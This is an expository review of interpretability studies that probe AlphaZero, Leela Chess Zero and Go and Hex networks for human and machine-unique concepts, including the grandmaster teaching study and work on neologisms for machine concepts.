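In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. The 2022 journal version adds error bars and revises some details.

McGrath and colleagues counted any function that turns a position into a number as a concept. Stockfish 8 supplied 93 of these functions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that people wrote Stockfish's evaluation of positions by hand until 2020, when a small neural network took over. The hand-written evaluation adds up terms such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, space, threats and king safety. The king safety term depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how many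 pawns shelter it. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves, most of them more specific, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For a concept that is a quantity, the probe minimises

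(1/N) · Σ (w·h + b − c)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|,

where h is the layer's representation of a position, c is the concept's value there, and N is the number of training positions, here 100,000. The formula leaves out a small penalty on the constant b. Because the penalty applies to the absolute size of each weight, it sets most weights to exactly zero, and the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 other positions by

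r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's reading and c̄ the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

Suppose Stockfish scores four positions at −2, 0, 0 and 2 pawns, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, which is high for a complicated concept. But if someone used this probe to enforce the limit "never fall more than 1.5 pawns behind", it would miss the violation in the first position, because it predicts −1 where Stockfish's score is −2.

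As controls, the researchers also fitted probes on the raw input and on the untrained network, as well as probes to predict random numbers. The random-number probes scored zero everywhere. A second training run of AlphaZero gave similar results.

### Which concepts appeared, and when

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 from layer 10, once training had reached 64,000 steps |
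| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, rising through all the layers |
| Difference in simple piece values | Readable only after training, better in deeper layers |
| Stockfish's material score, which depends on the position | Less readable from later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's threats score | Fairly low, and falling again late in training |
| Imbalance (such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) | Readable from early layers but not from the last |
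| Some pawn concepts | Close to zero throughout |

Many concepts were barely readable from the network until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, when the accuracy of reading them improved quickly. For most of them, accuracy rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell.

A low score may reflect the probe more than the network. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a layer with one activation per square that signals "the queen can be captured here". The penalty on the probe may leave nonzero weights only on the squares where queens are captured most often, so the probe misses possible captures elsewhere even though the network has all the information. They suspect the same penalty lowered the scores for pawn concepts, since the board usually has more pawns than other pieces.

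The decline of the threats score is harder to explain that way, because McGrath and colleagues found that the score became less readable as AlphaZero became stronger. Specific threats, such as mate in one, remained easy to read. The network may therefore still represent threats but weigh them differently from Stockfish, or it may store the total in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers add that the network may use a quantity for further calculations and then discard it, which could explain why scores become less readable in the later layers.

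This is a rare record of one network's concepts before and after much more training, which is the forestry company's situation. But the researchers fitted new probes at every checkpoint, using labels from Stockfish each time, so the results do not show whether a probe from step 100,000 would still work at step 1,000,000, even for concepts that remained readable. An old probe is even less likely to work for the threats score, because it is unlikely to do better than a new one trained for the purpose.

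The most extreme 0.05% of the total-score probe's errors included 12 positions in which the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, and many came halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches exchanges to the end before it evaluates a position, so its hand-written score doesn't have to allow for the recapture. AlphaZero's network does have to allow for it, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. The two programs' evaluations therefore agree on ordinary positions but differ on a recognisable group of unusual ones.

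### Concepts and AlphaZero's judgement

To see whether such concepts also matter to the output, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output v from human concepts alone, using

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b),

where c is now a list of concept values for the position and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the weight for a pawn is 0.2 and the weight for a rook 1.0. Being a pawn ahead then gives a value of about 0.20 and being a rook ahead about 0.76, and the ratio of the weights says that a rook is worth five pawns. In the real network, the ratios came close to the values that beginners learn (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) after 128,000 steps.

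They then used six of Stockfish's terms to explain AlphaZero's judgement, scaling each by how much it varies. Material and space were the first to matter, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, and imbalance ended with a weight near zero. In the preprint, space gained weight late, so the finer details of this order are less reliable. The weights compare the six terms only with one another and don't measure how much of AlphaZero's judgement all six leave unexplained.

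Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He thought the network at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety and in predicting which attacks would succeed.

### Openings in human and machine history

AlphaZero's first moves as White became less varied during training, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. The two might have changed in the same way if chess itself determined the order in which a learner discovers ideas. McGrath and colleagues compared them by the entropy of White's first move, which measures in bits how spread out the choices are. AlphaZero starts at log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, an even choice among all 20 legal first moves. After a million training steps it averaged 2.86 bits, as varied as an even choice among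 about seven moves. Human games recorded between 1400 and 1800 nearly all began by advancing the king's pawn two squares and had an entropy of 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits.

The comparison is rough. Only 135 games survive from the first four centuries, and most recorded human games were played by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's games include those it played as a beginner. AlphaZero's training also adds random noise to its move choices, so every first move keeps some probability.

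Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different move choices. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply at least 85% of the probability, and the other two gave the other reply at least 88%. Concepts developed similarly in the two runs that the researchers probed, but move choices could still differ sharply between runs. The forestry company therefore could not infer from a familiar set of concepts that a retrained system would make the same choices.

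### Stockfish's network and a chess transformer

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's neural network and explained some of the main differences between its evaluations and those of the engine's hand-written evaluation. Human concepts are less surprising here than in AlphaZero. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 learned to predict the score the hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search, so its training target already contained human concepts.

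Pálsson and Björnsson, from the same group, then tested several kinds of probe on a world-class chess program, because earlier studies had questioned how reliable probing is. Pálsson's 2024 thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, reports that how well a probe reads a concept correlates only moderately with how important the concept is. McGrath and colleagues' r² scores are therefore an uncertain guide to which concepts matter most in AlphaZero.

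*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that the early layers of a transformer, a newer type of network, matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and that deeper layers matched them less well. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. The result would fit McGrath and colleagues' explanation that a network uses a concept and then discards it or stores it in another form. Accuracy also fell significantly in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings don't help. This suggests that the network's representation of the concepts depends partly on familiar positions, though the probes may account for some of the fall if they were trained on ordinary games.

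### Hex and Go

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells and try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a program that had learned the game on a 9×9 board by AlphaZero's method. They used nine patterns that guides teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can still connect through the other.

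For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards with or without it and trained probes to tell the two apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells at random, in the same way on every board. This keeps the information but destroys the geometry, and they counted only a probe's gain in accuracy over the scrambled version. They also built 100 test boards per pattern on which the program would win only if it used the pattern.

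By the end of training, the probes could detect most of the patterns, and the program used all the helpful ones to win. Its play began to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it while learning to predict the search. Probes of the network can therefore miss things that the whole program already does. This also applies to AlphaZero, because McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, while the superhuman play comes from the network and search together.

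The program did worst on dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Probes read these cells less accurately, and the fully trained program still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) says that the network encodes such cells but plays there anyway, and omits that the encoding was also weaker. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program may have no reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same. This possibility is worrying for goal bounds because self-play rewards a network for concepts that help it win, while many bounds protect things that make no difference to the system's main task, such as a stand of aspens that the forestry company has no use for.

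In chess and Hex, the researchers had to write each concept as a rule. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, instead took concepts from comments that volunteers had written on about 10,000 Go games. They trained probes to predict, from a network's representation of a position, whether the comment would mention each of 30 common terms, such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move. They probed two networks, one that had learned to imitate human games and played at the level of a good amateur, and ELF OpenGo, which had learned through self-play and was much stronger.

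The probes' AUROC for "pincer", an attack on a stone near the corner, was 0.91 in both networks. For "atari" it was 0.69 in the imitator and 0.73 in the self-play network, and for "force" it was 0.58 in both, not far above chance. Across all the words, including ordinary ones that served as controls, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The comments could produce much of this agreement, so it doesn't show that the self-play network arrived at the same human concepts as the imitator, which had learned from people. Commentators often don't mention an atari that everyone can see, which makes the word hard to predict from any network. Patterns that the researchers could define by rule, such as a wall of four stones, don't depend on what commentators mention, and the probes averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on them. These patterns were easiest to read from the early layers, and the commentators'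 terms from the later ones.

### Features of Leela Chess Zero

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Leela Chess Zero without starting from a list of human concepts. Leela builds on AlphaZero's method and plays at grandmaster level even without search. The researchers trained sparse dictionaries, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to reproduce the calculations of every layer, then guessed what each feature detected from the squares where it was most active. For a selection of features, they wrote the guess as a rule and measured its precision (the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule) and recall (the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active).

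| What the feature appears to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn of one's own | 100% | 100% |
| A square that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square that an opposing rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The features match human concepts well for simple facts and less well for tactics. Lin, Jin and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to feature splitting. The last feature does not activate in nine out of ten mate threats that fit its rule, so a limit that relied on it alone would seldom apply.

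The researchers also changed features and watched the move probabilities, which the probing studies of AlphaZero and Go did not do. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than another capture. When the researchers copied the "opposing rook covers this square" feature onto the pawn's square, as if a rook defended it, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as a human player would expect.

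When Lin, Jin and colleagues deleted the network's "own pawn" feature on a square irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They infer that the network had given too much weight to defence. The feature identifies pawns exactly as people do, but its effect on this decision makes no sense to a chess player. They analyse this position in the most detail, and they could not interpret some of the network's features.

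### How much the concept searches can show

McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a system trained by self-play, and they conclude that researchers should expect to find them in a broader range of systems. This is a reasonable inference about which concepts are present, and the controls support it. The researchers add that their probes measure only correlation.

Chess also makes it unusually easy for human concepts to survive, because many of those on the list follow almost directly from the rules. A program that can't tell whether its king is in check can't choose legal moves, and any strong player, human or not, has to notice when it could lose its queen. King safety and space depend more on human judgement, so finding them in a network is better evidence that human concepts survive.

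The input also helps, because AlphaZero receives the board as separate grids, one for each type of piece on each side, so people have already decided what counts as a pawn. Further training cannot lead it to count two pawns as one, as the forestry system could come to count Pando's many trunks as one organism. AlphaZero had to learn how concepts built on these fixed categories relate to winning. A system that works from camera images also has to form the categories, and board games provide little evidence about how it would do that.

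A search that starts from human concepts cannot measure how much else the network represents. The 209 concepts on the list could cover most of the quantities AlphaZero's network relies on if there are 300 of them, but less than 1% if there are 30,000, and every r² could be the same in both cases. Even predicting Stockfish 8's score perfectly from the network's activations would show only that the network contains Stockfish 8's evaluation, and AlphaZero plays better than Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues say that their concepts reach only the earlier layers. They also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer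 in AlphaZero* (2025) argues that studying the machine through human concepts is a bias that limits what people can discover, and looks instead for concepts that people do not yet have.

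## AlphaZero concepts that human players lacked

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that no person has, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them. They published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

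H stands for what people know and M for what machines know, so M − H is what only machines know, or machine-unique knowledge. The main example comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators.

A program can outplay people without having any concept that they lack, because it may calculate more or reason in new ways with knowledge that people already have. Schut and colleagues set calculation aside and, for simplicity, use "superhuman knowledge" for both new reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge that people do not have. AlphaZero could therefore have superhuman knowledge in their sense without having any concept that is new to people.

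### Finding a concept in a plan

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a concept that has no name. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's own choices. From a given position, its search explores many lines of play and ends up preferring one. They assume that a concept explains this preference and that the network represents the concept as a direction in its activations. They call such a concept dynamic because it shows up over a sequence of positions, not in a single one.

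To find the direction, they solve

minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at some layer after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. Each position in the chosen line must score at least as high under the vector v as its counterpart in the rejected line. Most of the weights in v end up at zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. A vector of all zeros would satisfy every inequality, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.

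Suppose a layer has two activations, one for space on the queen's side of the board and one for pressure on the enemy king, and the margin is 1.

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 6) | (2, −2) |

With the vector (1, 0), the chosen line scores higher by 1 and then by 2, and the weights add up to 1. The vector (1.5, 0.5) also works, but its weights add up to 2, so the method returns (1, 0). The concept behind this plan is therefore gaining space on the queen's side, even if that means less pressure on the king.

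Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They also drop pairs of lines to which the search gave similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily.

A vector that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept, because some vector will nearly always fit. A layer of AlphaZero has up to 16,384 activations, each with its own weight to adjust, while a plan of 20 moves compared with 15 rejected lines gives at most 300 inequalities. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. They also tested the method on concepts with known labels, where it recovered good vectors from little data. They still expected many of the vectors they found to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, so most of the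 work went into filtering them.

### Filtering the candidates

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The positions therefore tend to require something AlphaZero learned late in training. People may have known it for centuries, so this step selects for complex concepts but does little to identify new ones.

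The next filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies all the inequalities for that vector. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the rest.

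This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The journal version reports this figure when describing the rule that the student network must not already have the concept. The removed vectors may therefore include many concepts that earlier checkpoints had already learned, so 97.6% is not necessarily the share of AlphaZero's concepts that cannot be taught.

As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved more on new prototypes of the same concept. In the examples shown, a student got as far in 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as AlphaZero had in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so part of their gain apparently came from learning better chess in general rather than the particular concept.

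Novelty was the last requirement. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basis vectors, which are the main directions along which the activations vary. They did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ are the first k basis vectors from the human games and from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that rebuild v as closely as possible. If the score is positive, AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector better than human games do.

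For example, let v be (0, 1) and k be 1. If the main direction in the human games is (1, 0), it cannot rebuild any of v, and the error is 1. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8), the best weight is 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors, 0.64.

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive at every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty test.

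The researchers looked for concepts in layer 19, the last in the main body of the network, and layer 23, in the part that outputs move probabilities. They chose these layers by comparing ranks. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions it covers, which they used as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They took 17,184 positions from each collection of games.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
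|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover about 5% more directions than the grandmasters' games. In the raw input they cover slightly fewer, so greater variety on the board does not obviously explain the difference.

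Both ranks come from AlphaZero's own network, so they compare two collections of games, not what people and AlphaZero understand. A grandmaster may understand a plan but never get a chance to play it, or may reject it as too risky. The plan would then be missing from the human games even though the grandmaster had the concept. The ranks also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. The two ranks for layer 19 add up to 16,126, less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions, so the human games could cover only directions that AlphaZero's games also cover, or the two could have no direction in common. The novelty score does compare individual directions, but it also depends on which games people played.

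### Four grandmasters

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all held or had held a world championship title. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In Phase 1 the players tried to find the best move in each puzzle. In Phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero's search selected. In Phase 3 they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concept to them.

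| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives the count as 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which matches the preprint's 44%.

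Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That error seems too small. If the 13 concepts are the observations, these changes, which total 11 puzzles, have a standard error of at least 0.32. At that value the gain would still be significant at the usual 5% level, though far less clearly. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change gives weaker support. If gains and losses were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 concepts that changed would show gains about 5.5% of the time.

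Statistical significance would show only that the scores rose between the two phases, not why they rose. The experiment with people had no control, unlike the experiment with student networks, in which some students trained on random positions. Nobody knows how much the four grandmasters would have improved after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that Phase 2 may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They think players at this level are less prone to priming because they routinely look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's record of 0 out of 12 suggests that this player was not looking for the right kind of move at the start.

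The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could raise their score by learning AlphaZero's style without learning the concept behind a particular puzzle. Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

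### A concept that one grandmaster learned

On one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In a Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3 (9.Be3), a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), which encourages Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

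The detour's only visible gain is that Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it weakens the king's shelter. Five moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen, traditionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and then continues developing pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it were not.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, White plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice five moves later. White then advances the pawn in front of its king on b1 from b2 to b4, which opens the position when Black cannot profit from it. The grandmaster missed this idea too and, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called the queen move "useful" and the plan to advance the b-pawn "not natural".

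Schut and colleagues describe the idea shared by the two puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles have in common or what makes them examples of one distinct concept. Their evidence that the grandmaster learned the concept is that the grandmaster solved two more puzzles after the teaching, which could have been luck. If the grandmaster could have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles without teaching, dividing the eight at random would have put both of those in the final test 21% of the time.

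Five concepts show no such gain, and four puzzles each are too few to establish why. Players may not have grasped the idea, or may have grasped it and then been given harder puzzles. Some of AlphaZero's plans are hard to learn from a few examples. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook to press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes many moves and gives Black time to respond. According to the search, only this plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues summarise the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A player who knew only the label would still have to work out when to hold back from a promising attack.

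### New concepts or new priorities

These plans may rest on concepts that people do not have, or AlphaZero may give familiar concepts different weights, which can also produce moves that look entirely foreign. Suppose a sacrifice gives up 3 points of material and gains 5 units of activity for the remaining pieces, while a quiet move gives up no material and gains 1 unit. A player who values a point of material at 1 and a unit of activity at 0.5 scores the sacrifice at −0.5 and the quiet move at 0.5. A player who uses the same two concepts but values a point of material at only 0.5 scores them at 1.0 and 0.5, and so prefers the sacrifice.

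Much of what Schut and colleagues report fits this explanation. They say that the elements of the queen-sacrifice concept are known from other contexts and that their combination was surprising. In their graph of links between concept vectors, AlphaZero's concept was connected to two ordinary ones, space and recapture. They conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts apply in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that people play against tired and fallible opponents, which rewards moves that AlphaZero would have no reason to prefer.

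Lin, Jin and colleagues extracted features from Leela Chess Zero, and three chess players rated them on a scale from 1 to 5 for how consistently they responded to one thing. Two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual activations. The players rated the same two types only 2.25 and 2.54 for complexity. In this network too, many of the parts look simple and familiar to people, and much of the strength presumably comes from how the network combines them.

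Some evidence favours the other reading. As in AlphaZero, human concepts were harder to read from the deeper layers of the chess transformer in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, where accuracy fell to 50–65%. Those layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, but they could instead contain something else, such as calculations that turn a position into a move.

Schut and colleagues also argue that a concept can be new even if its description sounds familiar. Existing words describe existing ideas, so any description will resemble known concepts, and a truly new concept may need a new term. A new concept may also be a special case of a general one, such as a sacrifice that is sound only with certain pieces on certain squares, and still involve considerations that no player has worked out. The point about language is fair, but it makes the claim of novelty hard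 to test, because a familiar description would then not be evidence either way.

A more direct test would score the positions in each prototype on a long list of human concepts, fit new weights to the scores to represent AlphaZero's priorities, and check whether the weighted sum prefers AlphaZero's line to the rejected ones on prototypes left out of the fit. If it did, nobody would need a new concept to explain the plan. If it failed even with a good list, the list would be missing a concept. The graph shows which concepts are linked to AlphaZero's, but not how much of AlphaZero's choice they leave unexplained. On the present evidence, familiar concepts with unfamiliar priorities are the simpler explanation, at least for the examples that Schut and colleagues describe.

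Under either reading, AlphaZero may still have the human concepts. M − H contains the concepts that machines have and people lack, but a limit on an AI system depends on H − M, the concepts that people have and machines lack, which Schut and colleagues did not measure. For example, a rule that AlphaZero must never fall three points behind in material would forbid the queen sacrifice, and anyone could check for violations by counting pieces. The rule would keep its meaning, though AlphaZero would have to give up some good moves. Extra concepts endanger a limit when they replace the concept it uses or change what that concept covers, and this study of the final network's extra concepts was not designed to detect either.

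### Concepts that nobody could learn

The filters removed any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from a small set of examples, so we can't infer from eight gains in 13 that experts can learn most of what AlphaZero represents.

The study doesn't estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could not learn, because it tested grandmasters only on concepts that had passed a teachability test. Suppose 24 of 1,000 candidate vectors pass. The other 976 might all be noise or concepts that every late checkpoint already has, or 500 of them might be real concepts that help AlphaZero win but take millions of games to acquire. In both cases, the grandmasters would receive puzzles drawn from the same 24 vectors and get the same scores.

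The method is also limited to concepts that are linear, need few activations and can account for a plan on their own. Schut and colleagues say that some concepts may be nonlinear and that a plan may depend on several concepts at once. A concept spread thinly over thousands of activations would be hard to find this way, and might well be hard to explain to a person too.

Teaching a concept to a network is also different from teaching it to people. The student was an earlier version of the same network, with the same design, the same inputs and much of the same training, so it may already have had most of what it needed. A grandmaster starts with different habits and has far less time. Schut and colleagues fixed the time allowed because of the players' schedules, and they suggest that players might learn more deeply with unlimited time, or with the chance to play moves against AlphaZero and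 see its replies. They chose top players because they expected only people at the frontier of the game to be able to learn machine-unique knowledge. Ordinary players might need a different kind of teaching, and some concepts may be impossible for anyone to learn.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have been able to study superhuman programs since AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program estimated how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Human moves became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same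 situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

This shows that people can change how they play after seeing better play from machines, and that the change can spread through a whole profession. It is weaker evidence that players learned the machines' concepts, because a professional can memorise a program's opening moves and benefit from them without knowing why they work. As in the grandmaster study, a program rates the quality of play, so playing more like the programs counts as playing better. The comparison is also between periods, so other changes in how professionals train could explain part of the improvement.

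Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that the general concept behind AlphaGo's famous Move 37, if there is one, had yet to be understood nine years after the match. In chess, Schut and colleagues mention a book, *Game Changer*, that analysed some of AlphaZero's prominent ideas in detail, but they cite only preliminary work on whether human players have been adopting them.

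### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, so they didn't have to describe the concepts in words. This works because grandmasters are used to learning from examples. Hewitt and colleagues argue that in general people will need neologisms, or new words, for machine concepts. Kim co-authored both papers.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they appear to share a concept. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single activation in a language model, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. Such a word would also save people from repeating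 a long explanation, and they could combine it with other words in sentences. To be useful, it has to apply often enough to be worth learning and be specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that larger models trained on more data come ever closer to human understanding, so the gap between models and people will close without new words. They reply that people will never be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that seem meaningless to people but alter a model's answer. They also say that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, since by definition these machines do things that people do not yet know how to do.

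Adversarial examples do suggest that models and people differ at the edges of concepts, because the two classify these inputs differently. Superhuman performance is weaker evidence of different concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person, but it uses a concept of multiplication that people gave it. Whether a superhuman machine has different concepts depends on how it achieves its performance, and AlphaZero may be using familiar concepts with different priorities. Hewitt and colleagues call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable" based on the grandmaster study, which is a stronger claim than a study with four players and no control group can support.

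Another objection is that people don't need new words because they can describe a new concept with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, and reply that the descriptions would be cumbersome, as if people had to explain what a house is each time they mentioned one. This is an argument that new words would be convenient, but it does not establish the claim in their title that people can't understand AI without them.

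*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth, tests the idea in language models. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding, before any further processing. The researchers trained only the new word's embedding, using 2,100 examples, and kept the rest of the model fixed. Each example had a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. It also had an answer that showed the concept, for example by being one sentence long, and the model's ordinary answer for contrast.

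To measure the effect, they computed how much of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the training examples the new word closed:

(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. If the new word brings answers down to 2 sentences, it closes 40.9/41.7, or 98%, of the gap, the figure the researchers report for this concept. The average over seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, was 92%. Long answers were the exception, at 36%.

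The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions of them. They checked each description by putting it in place of the word and measuring the behaviour again. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's first single-word synonym closed only 25%. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word meaning a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work as synonyms for models but not for people.

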